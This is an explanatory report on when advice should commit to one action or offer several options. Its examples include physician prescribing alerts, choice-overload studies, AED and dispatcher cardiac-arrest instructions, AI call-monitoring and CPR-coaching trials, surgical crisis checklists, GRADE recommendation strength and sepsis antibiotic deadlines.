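| 2 | 55.2% | 66.7% | 51.7% |
| 3 | 58.8% | 75.0% | 66.4% |
| 4 | 55.2% | 80.0% | 76.7% |

A doctor who worries about one NSAID probably worries about the whole class, so doctors' opinions of different NSAIDs are unlikely to be independent. Allowing for this would shrink the expected rise from two drugs to four, but also the rise from one to two. Liking particular drugs may explain part of the effect, but not the whole pattern.

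Altinger and colleagues propose that the list works as a recommendation. Doctors may sort the options into NSAIDs and everything else, and infer from the number of NSAIDs which class is recommended. They cite an earlier experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues, in which doctors chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when those treatments shared a single line and each preferred treatment had its own. The trial did not test this explanation. A direct test would compare the list with an alert that named one drug and stated explicitly that guidelines recommend the whole class over opioids.

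If the explanation is right, the longer alert was in some ways more committed to one recommendation. All its suggestions were to switch from an opioid to an anti-inflammatory, and they differed only in a detail that hardly mattered. The firefighter's list at the start, by contrast, included opposite actions, moving further in and getting out.

### Accepting advice and choosing well

The trial measured whether doctors left the existing plan, not whether they chose the best treatment. The researchers picked NSAIDs with similar risks and benefits, asked doctors to assume costs were equal and told them there was no single right answer. They also wrote the cases so that keeping the existing plan was reasonable. Medical Economics (2025) reported that several alternatives made physicians more likely to choose "higher-quality care", but the trial didn't measure quality. The back-pain scenario best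 supports that claim, since the researchers describe NSAIDs as safer and more effective than opioids for low-back pain in general.

The alternatives were interchangeable, so no choice from the list could be wrong, and the trial therefore doesn't measure *q*, a person's skill at picking from a list. More than half the decisions in the one-alternative group went against the suggestion, which contradicts the commit-or-list rule's assumption that people always act on a single recommendation.

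The rule can also account for whether people act on the advice. Suppose they act on a single recommendation with probability *u*₁ and on something from a list with probability *u*₂, and that keeping the existing plan is worth no more than a wrong action. Committing is then worth *u*₁*pV*, and listing is worth *u*₂*PqV* − *D*. If *p* is 0.70 and *P* is 0.95, as in the earlier example, the skill a person needs for the list to break even depends heavily on which study's acceptance rates apply.

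| Acceptance rates | Single recommendation (*u*₁) | List (*u*₂) | *q* needed with no loss from delay | *q* needed when *D*/*V* is 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on the advice | 100% | 100% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 2025 trial, both cases | 44.0% | 62.1% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 1995 survey | 72% | 53% | 1.00 | impossible |

With the 2025 rates, even the novice from that example, with a *q* of 0.70, would do better with the list if delay did no harm. With the 1995 rates, a person who always picked correctly would do only as well with the list as with a single recommendation. Neither study measured acceptance of advice whose items differed in quality, so these figures show how much the disagreement matters but cannot resolve it.

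Doctors may also accept fewer suggestions in a clinic than in a survey. MDedge's *Drug price alerts convince 12% of clinicians to change prescriptions* describes a study of alerts that showed what a patient would pay and offered any cheaper alternatives. One in eight primary care clinicians revised prescriptions after receiving the alerts. They did so because of price, so the figure is not directly comparable with the trial's 44% and 62%, but it suggests that an online case overstates how readily busy doctors change their decisions.

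### When more options cause trouble

The 1995 survey is an early example of what psychologists later called *choice overload*, in which extra options make people put off choosing or leave them less satisfied with what they chose. In the most famous demonstration, at a tasting table in an American grocery store, 30% of the shoppers who saw 6 jams later bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. Researchers who tried to repeat the study in a German supermarket found no such effect.

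Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of offering more options was 0.02 standard deviations, or practically zero. However, more options caused strong overload in some experiments and clearly helped in others. People with expertise or firm preferences tended to benefit. This fits the 2025 trial, whose participants routinely prescribe painkillers.

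In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and found a significant overload effect once they accounted for the circumstances. Overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, or people were unsure what they wanted or were trying to limit their effort.

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that both analyses reflect an inverted U. The first few options help because one of them may suit the person better, and later ones take more effort to compare than they are worth. The number of options at the peak varies by situation, so experiments comparing the same two list lengths can show a benefit in one setting and harm in another. The average small set in the 2010 analysis had 7 options and the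 average large set had 34. The doctors in the trial never had more than five, counting the existing plan, so they may not have reached the peak.

Zhang and Xu expect a time limit to make comparing options harder and to move the peak towards shorter lists. Neither study of family doctors tested this. The 1995 survey was sent by post, and the 2025 trial discarded the fastest answers. People did best with a single option in the drone experiment, which imposed a deadline and had one right action per round.

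One study in the 2010 analysis varied time pressure directly. People chose from 6 or 30 chocolates and rated their satisfaction. The larger set reduced satisfaction by a negligible 0.08 standard deviations without time pressure and by 1.21, a very large effect, with it. Each comparison involved only 21 people, so the effect under time pressure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to more than 2 standard deviations. Lower satisfaction also doesn't show that people chose the wrong chocolate.

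## Cardiac arrest instructions from devices and dispatchers

In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the nearest person is often a relative with no medical training, who can't weigh up treatments while the patient is dying. Doctors and engineers have weighed them up in advance and built their conclusions into defibrillators, emergency call scripts and operating-room checklists, which tell rescuers what to do next. The instructions are sometimes wrong, so the designers also had to decide which mistakes to tolerate.

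### How a defibrillator chooses an instruction

An automated external defibrillator, or AED, is a portable device that can give the heart an electric shock. Shocks help only with some rhythms. In *ventricular fibrillation* the heart muscle quivers instead of beating, and a shock can stop the quivering so that a normal beat returns. In *asystole* the heart has almost no electrical activity, and a shock does not restart it. A bystander cannot tell the two apart by looking at the patient, so the AED does it:

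1. The rescuer switches on the AED and sticks two pads to the patient's chest. The pads pick up the heart's electrical signal and can also deliver a shock.
2. The AED tells everyone to stop touching the patient, because chest compressions distort the signal.
3. It measures features of the signal, such as its height and rate, and classifies the rhythm as shockable or non-shockable.
4. If the rhythm is shockable, the AED charges and tells the rescuer to stand clear and press a button. Otherwise it tells the rescuer to continue cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which consists of chest compressions with or without rescue breaths.
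5. After two minutes of CPR, it analyses the rhythm again.

The AED gives the rescuer one of its two instructions even when the signal is ambiguous, as with very weak fibrillation. It never shows the rescuer a probability or a list of possible rhythms.

### Accuracy goals and field results

*Sensitivity* is the share of shockable rhythms for which an AED advises a shock, and *specificity* is the share of other rhythms for which it does not. The American Heart Association set separate goals for different rhythms in 1997. HMP Global Learning Network's *Performance Aspects Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities AEDs* gives an example that helps explain why one overall accuracy figure is not enough. A hypothetical AED that advises a shock for 95 of 100 shockable rhythms and withholds it for 990 of 1,000 others is 98.6% accurate overall. An AED that never advised a shock would be useless, but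 it would still be 90.9% accurate on the same rhythms.

The table compares the goals with results from Greater Paris. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) covers 285 cardiac arrests that fire brigade crews treated there in 2021 and January 2022.

| Rhythm | Correct advice | Goal | Correct in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 657 of 692 (94.9%) |
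| Rapid ventricular tachycardia (a very fast beat from the lower chambers) | Shock | Over 75% | Not reported |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Other organised rhythms, such as a very slow beat | No shock | Over 95% | 1,077 of 1,085 (99.3%) |
| Asystole | No shock | Over 95% | 617 of 619 (99.7%) |

The strictest goal is for normal rhythms, because someone may attach an AED to a person who has only fainted, and a shock could send a healthy heart into fibrillation. A shock during asystole is less harmful, and the main harm is that it interrupts compressions. Missing fibrillation is serious, but the patient continues to get compressions and the AED checks again two minutes later. Rapid tachycardia has the lowest goal because it is hard to distinguish from fast rhythms that do not need a shock.

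The Paris figures probably overstate the device's accuracy. The researchers included only patients for whom the AED advised a shock at its first analysis, which left out anyone whose fibrillation it missed then. Sixteen normal rhythms are also far too few to show that specificity is above 99%. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

In *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children in cardiac arrest, the AED wrongly advised a shock for 3 of 1,515 non-shockable rhythms and failed to advise one for 9 of 85 shockable rhythms. Seven of those nine misses were among the 12 cases of weak fibrillation or rapid tachycardia, and the other two were among the 73 cases of ordinary fibrillation.

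### Checking again before a shock

The two-minute wait between analyses harms patients whose fibrillation returns soon after a shock. More than half of patients relapse after a successful first shock, and 82% of relapses happen within a minute. The AED in the Paris study therefore also analysed the rhythm during compressions, reading the distorted signal for 16 seconds at a time. If the rhythm looked shockable after at least a minute of CPR, the AED prompted the rescuer to pause and took a clean five-second reading before advising a shock.

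The first reading flagged 497 clearly classified rhythms as shockable, and 117 of them (24%) were not. After the second reading, the AED advised 377 shocks, of which three were wrong. The second reading also rejected six cases of real fibrillation, and 28% of patients had at least one unnecessary pause in compressions, typically lasting 10 seconds. This is an example of the middle zone in Pauker and Kassirer's analysis, where a test is worth doing despite its drawbacks. The AED reduces uncertainty by measuring again, and the rescuer only has to stop compressions for a few seconds.

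### The dispatcher's two questions

Most people who find someone collapsed have no AED. The American Heart Association's guideline on basic life support, *Part 7* (2025), reports that bystanders used an AED in 7.9% of adult cardiac arrests outside hospital in the United States in 2024. Bystanders are much more likely to have a phone. The dispatcher who answers an emergency call asks whether the person is conscious and whether they are breathing normally. If both answers are no, the dispatcher treats the case as a cardiac arrest, sends an ambulance and tells the caller how to do chest compressions.

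The questions leave out the pulse because even health professionals often take too long to check for one or misjudge whether it is there. Under the guideline, professionals should spend no more than 10 seconds looking for a pulse and assume an arrest if they do not definitely feel one. The word "normally" matters because as many as 40% to 60% of people in cardiac arrest gasp. Callers may describe the gasping as snoring or breathing, and it is a common reason for missing an arrest.

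Bray, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science*, recommend that dispatch centres use a standard procedure of this kind and try to miss as few arrests as possible. They strongly recommend both the procedure and giving CPR instructions, although they rate the certainty of the supporting evidence as very low.

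Dispatchers can also choose whether to ask for compressions and breaths or compressions alone, and the better choice depends on the rescuer's skill. Bray and colleagues describe a study from the 1980s in which 31% of patients survived when bystanders gave both correctly, 8% when they gave both incorrectly, and 20% when they gave compressions alone. Bystanders who were health professionals gave both correctly 58% of the time, compared with 42% for other bystanders. On these figures, asking for both would save 21.3% of the professionals' patients (0.58 × 31% + 0.42 × 8%) but only 17.7% of the other bystanders' patients, compared with 20% for compressions alone.

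Compressions alone would therefore be better for untrained rescuers, and compressions with breaths slightly better for professionals. The two methods break even when the rescuer has a 52% chance of performing the combined method correctly. The study did not adjust for differences between patients, and the rescuers used an older ratio of compressions to breaths. Still, the American Heart Association's current advice follows the same pattern, accepting compressions alone from untrained bystanders and encouraging trained ones to add breaths.

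### Minutes lost before the first compression

*Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a review of avoidable delays, reports that permanent brain damage accelerates after about four minutes without blood flow or CPR. Callers often take at least that long to start CPR. In *Performance of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation integrating with mouth-and-nose covering instructions*, most of the delay before the COVID-19 pandemic came after the dispatcher recognised the arrest. The median times from the start of the call were 71 seconds to recognition, 189 seconds to the start of CPR instructions and 246 seconds to the first compression.

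During the pandemic, dispatchers also told callers to cover the patient's mouth and nose, and the median time to the first compression rose by about 15 seconds. Other things changed too, so the extra instruction may not explain the whole increase, but it illustrates how adding steps before the most important one can delay it.

*What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* cites research in which up to a third of bystanders did not give CPR even with instructions over the phone. One known reason for reluctance is fear of hurting someone who does not need CPR.

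### Injuries to people who were not in arrest

Dispatchers who try to identify every cardiac arrest will tell callers to start CPR on many people who do not need it. In one study from Washington state, dispatchers gave callers CPR instructions for 1,700 people, and 762 of those people (45%) were not in cardiac arrest when the ambulance arrived. Some may have been in arrest earlier and recovered.

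*Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest* (Williamson, Heng and colleagues, 2024) combined that study with four others from the United States, Japan and Singapore. Of 1,031 people who received compressions but were not in arrest when professionals assessed them, nine had an injury or complication, such as a broken rib or minor bleeding, and another 24 had symptoms such as chest pain. Sixty-one died in hospital, but the original researchers attributed none of these deaths to CPR.

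These studies may have missed injuries, because they relied mainly on medical records and a broken rib may not become obvious until later. Most patients received compressions for less than five minutes, and the review had no separate figures for frail or elderly people. Among people who are actually in cardiac arrest, who usually receive CPR for longer, 30% to 45% have injuries.

Only the Singapore study had a comparison group. Of the 173 people who received compressions, 32 died in hospital (18%), compared with 13 of the 130 who did not receive them (10%). The review compared deaths in the emergency department and later deaths separately, and neither difference was significant. When the two are combined, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 20. The most likely explanation is that callers gave compressions to people who looked closer to death, but the comparison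 can't rule out that the compressions did some harm.

### How likely an arrest must be

Compressions are worthwhile when the probability of an arrest exceeds the action threshold, which is harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit. The benefit depends on how much survival falls without compressions. In the United States, 10.5% of adults treated for cardiac arrest outside hospital in 2024 survived to go home or to another facility. *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* reports that the chance of survival falls by an estimated 10% for every minute without CPR. If this means 10% of the remaining chance, five minutes without CPR would reduce survival from 10.5% to 6.2%, so compressions would save 4.3 lives per 100 people in arrest.

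To compare injuries with deaths, suppose that 100 non-fatal injuries are as bad as one death. The table gives the threshold under three assumptions about people who are not in arrest.

| Assumed harm from compressions | Harm per 100 people, counted in deaths | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in 0.9%, as in the five studies | 0.009 | 0.2% |
| The same injuries, plus deaths in 0.29% | 0.30 | 6.5% |
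| Injuries in 45%, the highest rate among people in arrest | 0.45 | 9.5% |

The second row allows for the limited size of the studies, since even if none of 1,031 people died because of CPR, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.29%. In Washington state, 55% of the people for whom callers received instructions were in arrest, far above all three thresholds. A dispatcher who thinks an arrest is possible but unlikely can still be right to say "push hard and fast in the centre of the chest" without adding that it might be unnecessary.

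The benefit is less certain than the calculation suggests. In the HeartRunner trial, sending trained volunteers to nearby cardiac arrests increased bystander CPR and defibrillation but did not significantly improve 30-day survival (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). Halving the assumed benefit would roughly double the thresholds, but the highest would still be only 17%. The chance that a caller won't follow the instruction does not change the thresholds, because it reduces the expected benefit and harm in the same proportion.

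These figures apply to chest compressions, which do little damage when unnecessary. The threshold for telling someone to inject a powerful drug or cut into a person's neck would be much higher.

### AI that listens for cardiac arrest

Dispatchers following a script still have to interpret what a frightened caller tells them. In Copenhagen, researchers tested an AI model that analyzed live emergency calls and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a set level, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen.

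Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) report the randomised trial in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The model processed 169,049 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. It found more arrests than dispatchers did but raised many more false alarms.

| All calls the model processed | AI model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
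| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

When the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly assigned the dispatcher to see the alert or not. The main comparison covered 654 confirmed arrests.

| Confirmed arrests that the model detected | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
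| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was significant, and the alerts made almost no difference to what dispatchers did. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who did not see it.

Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The result is compatible with anything from a small loss to an improvement of about 7 points. The potential benefit was also limited because the model could speed up only recognition, and much of the delay before compressions comes later in the call.

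Dispatchers had reason to doubt the alerts, since only 17.8% were correct. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers in both groups had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more calls that did not need one. Only about 3.4% of the alerts that would have changed a dispatcher's decision were therefore for real arrests (54/1,573). This figure is more useful than 17.8% for judging the alerts, because many of the correct ones were for arrests that dispatchers had already recognised.

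Whether 3.4% is high enough depends on the action. For compressions, it is above the 0.2% threshold calculated from observed injuries but below the two more pessimistic thresholds. Sending a full response to every alert would mean about 28 unnecessary responses for each extra arrest, but would have increased the number of ambulances sent by only 2.7%. Asking the caller again whether the person is awake and breathing normally would take fewer resources.

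The alert was also less committed than it could have been. It reported a suspected arrest but left the dispatcher free to ignore it, like the status displays that Sarter and Schroeder tested with pilots. Dispatchers who accepted the alert had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out that the model gave no reasons for its predictions. Reasons might have helped dispatchers spot false alarms, but they would have had to read them while talking to the caller. An alert that gave dispatchers the next question to ask might have worked better, but the trial did not test one.

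Dispatchers also depart from rules that involve no AI. *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes research that found dispatchers in the same region of Denmark called nearby volunteers in only 57% of eligible cases. The service has since changed its system to make these decisions more consistent.

*Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, found only three studies that tested AI for recognising cardiac arrest and organising the response.

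### AI that coaches the caller

A newer approach is to have AI give the CPR instructions. The Safar Center for Resuscitation Research's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* describes a 2026 study that first tested several general-purpose AI models. These models covered the basic steps well but missed details needed for high-quality CPR. The researchers then built ChatCPR from dispatchers' training materials and resuscitation guidelines. In simulated emergencies, it gave every instruction on the researchers' basic and advanced checklists. It also scored higher than human dispatchers in a comparison using recordings of real calls.

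The biggest improvements were in assessing the patient and in explaining how deep and fast to push and how to let the chest rise again. Checklist scores do not show whether a caller would have pushed correctly or sooner, and a recorded caller cannot respond to the AI's questions. A complete set of instructions can be worse than a short one if it delays the first compression. UC San Diego's *AI powered CPR coach outperforms 911 dispatchers in guiding bystander resuscitation* acknowledges that the system still needs real-world trials and safeguards.

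### Crisis checklists in the operating room

Surgical teams have far more training than bystanders, but they also forget steps in rare emergencies. A crisis checklist lists the steps for an event such as severe bleeding or cardiac arrest during surgery. The team should carry out all the steps that apply, rather than choose among them as they would with a list of options.

In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) tested crisis checklists with 17 operating-room teams in 106 simulated crises. Each team handled some crises with checklists and others from memory. The teams missed 23% of lifesaving steps when working from memory and 6% when using checklists.

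Other simulations had similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* describes one on a surgical ward, where staff omitted 10% of critical steps with a written aid, compared with 33% without it. In a simulated intensive care unit, a checklist raised the number of key steps completed from seven to nine.

Stress may explain part of the benefit. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient under high or low stress. High stress did not impair their well-rehearsed checklist actions, but it worsened their communication, recall of the case and overall performance. A written checklist can support staff's memory when stress makes it less reliable, especially for steps they rarely practise.

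A team using a checklist must still decide what kind of crisis it faces. If it opens the page for an allergic reaction when the patient is bleeding, it may carefully follow the wrong steps. The simulations measured missed steps, so the fall from 23% to 6% does not show that patients' chance of survival would rise by 17 percentage points.

Evidence from real operations is much weaker. *Simulation Competition Enhances Emergency Manual Uses During Actual Critical Events* cites the case of a four-month-old who survived malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs, after the team used an emergency manual, but nobody can know what the team would have done without it. For *Free Emergency Manual Books Improve Actual Clinical Use During Crisis in China*, Huang, Hoang and colleagues (2019) gave copies of a translated manual to hospital anaesthesia departments and surveyed their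 use. They concluded that free copies increased use in real crises. A manual must be used to help patients, but its use doesn't show how many survived.

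## Suspected sepsis and the grading of guideline advice

Crisis checklists contain steps that most experts agree on. Clinical guidelines also cover decisions where the evidence is weak or patients want different things, so the panels that write them have to tell doctors how strong each recommendation is. Many panels do this with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) reports that more than 110 organisations endorse the system.

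GRADE recommendations are either *strong* or *conditional* (some panels say "weak"). A strong recommendation usually begins "we recommend", and Lima and colleagues paraphrase it as "just do it". A conditional one begins "we suggest" and is right for most patients but not all. Both usually name a single action, so a conditional recommendation is still a commitment, though a hedged one.

### How a panel chooses the strength

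The panel first rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies are biased, imprecise or inconsistent, if they tested somewhat different patients or treatments, or if researchers seem to have left unfavourable results unpublished. It then considers four factors, which the *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* sets out:

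- **Benefit and harm:** a larger gap between them favours a strong recommendation.
- **Certainty of evidence:** higher certainty favours a strong recommendation.
- **Patients' values:** the more patients differ in what they want, or the less the panel knows about it, the stronger the case for a conditional recommendation.
- **Resources:** a costly treatment is less likely to get a strong recommendation.

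Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, treats cost as a secondary factor that matters mostly when a panel is advising a whole health system.

Values and the balance of benefit and harm affect each other. Suppose a drug prevents three strokes and causes two serious bleeds for every 100 people who take it. A patient who minds the two equally should take it. A patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a stroke should refuse, because two bleeds then count as four strokes. If the drug prevented ten strokes, only a patient who minded a bleed more than five times as much as a stroke should refuse. Few people would mind a bleed that much, so the panel could make a strong recommendation without asking patients.

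With the weaker drug, the doctor cannot learn from medical evidence which kind of patient they are treating, so a conditional recommendation calls for a conversation with the patient. An AI advisor could reasonably describe both options, or ask the patient which outcome worries them more and then recommend one.

Lima and colleagues concede that this conversation could be useful for strong recommendations too, but say that doctors lack the time. The grade therefore also helps doctors decide which conversations to have.

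A panel may choose a conditional grade because patients disagree or because the evidence is poor. Asking patients about their values does little to resolve poor evidence, so an advisor that turned every "we suggest" into a list of options would sometimes ask people to settle a scientific question.

Panels have other ways of expressing doubt. The examples below come from the latest international guideline on sepsis, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), which contains 129 statements.

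| Form of statement | Example | Equivalent for an advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendation | Use norepinephrine before dopamine to raise blood pressure in septic shock | Commitment |
| Conditional recommendation | Add vasopressin, a second drug, if the patient needs more and more norepinephrine | Commitment with a hedge |
| Either/or | After the initial fluids, give further fluid liberally or sparingly, depending on the patient and the hospital | Option list |
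| Insufficient evidence | Methylene blue when other drugs are failing | Abstention |

The panel offers an either/or choice when it judges two approaches equal on every factor. When it makes no recommendation, it can still give useful information, such as the fact that 69% of its members never or almost never use methylene blue as a rescue treatment.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE discourages strong recommendations when certainty is low, because a panel that is unsure of a treatment's effects can rarely be sure that the benefits outweigh the harms. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, list five exceptions:

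1. The patient may die, and the treatment might help.
2. The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established, so the panel recommends against the treatment.
3. Two treatments seem to work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper.
4. Two treatments definitely work equally well, and one may be more dangerous or costly.
5. The treatment might cause a catastrophe, so the panel recommends against it.

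MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, describes these as situations where the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved its recommendation wrong. For the first situation, it also requires that side effects not be prohibitive and that any extra cost be small relative to the benefit.

Panels often make strong recommendations on low-quality evidence when no exception applies. Yao and colleagues examined guidelines from two American heart organisations and a society of cancer specialists, and found 354 strong recommendations that rested on low-quality evidence. Only 66 (19%) fitted an exception. These organisations used their own grading systems, so they did not break rules they had adopted, but their readers could still have mistaken weak evidence for strong.

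*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, a study of eight national guidelines, reports more favourable results. Its reviewers could match 55 of 78 such recommendations to an exception, most often the one for life-threatening conditions. But none of the guidelines had cited an exception as its reason, so the reviewers supplied the justifications afterwards, which is easier than applying a rule in advance.

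An AI advisor that based its confidence on the word "recommend" would repeat any errors in the grading. It would do better to base its advice on the strength of the recommendation and its stated confidence on the certainty of the evidence.

### Deadlines for antibiotics

The advice on antibiotics for suspected sepsis is a prominent example of strong advice based on weak evidence. Delaying treatment may lead to deaths, but early sepsis can resemble other illnesses. The 2026 guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of suspicion. Sepsis is *definite* when tests and examination confirm it, *probable* when it is the most likely diagnosis, *possible* when another diagnosis is also likely, and *unlikely* when the signs do not fit or something else explains them better. The deadline for giving antibiotics depends on this level and on whether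 the patient is in *shock*, meaning that the circulation is failing.

| Likelihood of sepsis | With shock | Without shock |
|---|---|---|
| Definite or probable | Antibiotics at once, ideally within 1 hour (strong) | Antibiotics at once, ideally within 1 hour (strong) |
| Possible | Antibiotics at once, ideally within 1 hour (strong) | Investigate quickly, and give antibiotics within 3 hours if concern about infection persists (conditional) |
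| Unlikely | No specific deadline | Hold off and watch the patient closely (conditional) |

The one-hour limit runs from when staff recognise the condition, and the three-hour limit runs from when they first suspect it. Even the conditional advice for possible sepsis specifies what the doctor should do now and when to stop investigating.

The action threshold explains why shock changes the advice. Suppose a doctor can treat at once or spend three hours on tests that will settle the diagnosis, and that giving 100 patients unnecessary antibiotics does as much harm as 0.5 deaths. If the delay causes 3 extra deaths per 100 infected patients in shock, the threshold for treating at once is 0.5/3.5, or 14%. If it causes 0.5 extra deaths per 100 infected patients without shock, the threshold is 50%. With these invented figures, a doctor who puts the chance of infection between 14% and 50% would treat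 patients in shock at once and investigate first in the others, as the panel advises.

The advice for patients without shock depends heavily on how many deaths delay causes. If waiting three hours caused only 0.1 extra deaths per 100 patients, the threshold would rise to 83%, and many patients with probable sepsis could wait for tests too.

Nobody knows how much delaying antibiotics affects survival in suspected sepsis. Prescott and colleagues rate the evidence for every antibiotic deadline as very low certainty. Most of it comes from 44 observational studies, in which patients who got antibiotics earlier tended to survive more often, though the uncertainty ranges included no difference. Doctors may have treated some patients late because their illness was hard to recognise or the hospital was overcrowded, and either could raise the death rate even if the delay itself did no harm.

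Two randomised trials found no link between earlier treatment and survival, but they mostly enrolled patients without shock, and the gap in treatment times was well under three hours. In one, with 872 patients, a package of first-hour treatments brought antibiotics forward by 73 minutes. The result was compatible with effects ranging from 52% fewer deaths to 39% more.

The exception for life-threatening conditions fits septic shock well, since the risk of death is high and the link between timing and survival was strongest there. It fits probable sepsis without shock less well. The recommendation for those patients is just as strong, although the link is weaker and most patients in the disappointing trials were like them.

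The 2026 panel kept the deadlines from the 2021 edition but lowered its rating of the evidence for patients in shock from low to very low. It also added a conditional recommendation that ambulance and flight crews give antibiotics on the way to hospital if the patient has probable or definite septic shock and is more than an hour from a hospital assessment.

### Treating people who have no infection

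The main objection to a fixed deadline is that it pushes doctors to treat before they know what is wrong. The 2016 edition set a one-hour deadline for everyone with sepsis, with or without shock. The Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to endorse it, partly because it expected such rules to cause unnecessary treatment. Antibiotics can cause side effects, disturb the body's normal bacteria and encourage resistance, which also harms future patients. Prescott and colleagues estimate that 10% to 30% of patients initially treated for sepsis turn out not to have a bacterial infection.

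That figure doesn't show that doctors treat too many people. With a threshold of 14%, a doctor would be right to treat a patient in shock who had a 20% chance of being infected. But an average of 10% to 30% also doesn't show that the deadline is harmless. The deadline matters for patients whom doctors would otherwise have investigated first, and far more of them may be uninfected. The cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen had the same problem.

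The panel replies that, since 2021, the three-hour window has given doctors time to investigate the patients most likely to be uninfected. It adds that doctors should keep looking for other diagnoses after starting treatment, and stop the antibiotics if they find one. In *Key Updates for the 2026 Adult Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines*, a Society of Critical Care Medicine podcast, the guideline's leaders describe prompt treatment and careful use of antibiotics as joint aims. For example, new recommendations discourage routine use of antifungal drugs.

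Stopping early limits the harm of a wrong commitment, but the reply depends on doctors judging honestly whether sepsis is possible or probable. A hospital that measures its staff against the one-hour target gives them a reason to call a doubtful case probable. Under GRADE, strong recommendations are often suitable as performance measures, and conditional ones are less suitable. Hospitals are therefore more likely to enforce the one-hour deadline than the three-hour investigation.

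Critics also say the guideline as a whole is too confident. *New Sepsis Guidelines Released!*, from PulmCCM, a website for critical-care doctors, says the campaign's advice has an authority "undiminished by a lack of strong supporting evidence."

### Early goal-directed therapy

The campaign had already had to withdraw one prominent standard. In 2001, Emanuel Rivers and colleagues at a Detroit hospital published a randomised trial of *early goal-directed therapy*, a six-hour protocol for patients with severe sepsis or septic shock. Staff put a catheter into a large vein near the heart and worked through a series of targets:

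1. They gave fluids until the pressure in the vein reached a set range.
2. They gave drugs to bring arterial blood pressure into its own range.
3. They measured the oxygen left in blood returning to the heart. If it was below 70%, they transfused red blood cells, and if that was not enough they gave a drug to strengthen the heartbeat.

In hospital, 30.5% of patients treated with the protocol died, compared with 46.5% of those given standard care. The campaign adopted the targets in its first guideline in 2004, and in 2008 it made them a strong recommendation while rating the evidence as low quality. Three larger trials then compared the protocol with usual care.

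| Trial | Patients | Hospitals | Deaths with the protocol | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, 2001 | 263 | 1, in the United States | 30.5% in hospital | 46.5% in hospital |
| ProCESS, 2014 | 1,341 | 31, in the United States | 21.0% by 60 days | 18.9% by 60 days |
| ARISE, 2014 | 1,600 | 51, mostly in Australia and New Zealand | 18.6% by 90 days | 18.8% by 90 days |
| ProMISe, 2015 | 1,260 | 56, in England | 29.5% by 90 days | 29.2% by 90 days |

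None of the three trials found a significant benefit from the full protocol. ProCESS also tested a simpler protocol without the mandatory catheter, and 18.2% of the patients on it died. In ProMISe, patients on the full protocol spent longer in intensive care. The campaign dropped the targets in 2016.

The 2001 result may have been partly luck. The trial had only 263 patients, so the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4 to 28 percentage points. Staff also knew which treatment each patient was getting. By the later trials, usual care had improved, and most patients had received antibiotics and fluids before the researchers assigned them to a group. Those trials therefore show that the catheter and the extra targets added nothing to prompt basic care, but prompt care may still have helped patients in 2001.

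The exception for life-threatening conditions would probably have permitted the 2008 recommendation, since the patients were in danger of dying and the protocol might have saved them. The exception's weakness is that a panel under pressure to act can turn one promising trial into a standard. Under GRADE, a strong recommendation also implies that research money should go to other questions, but these patients needed further research on this one.

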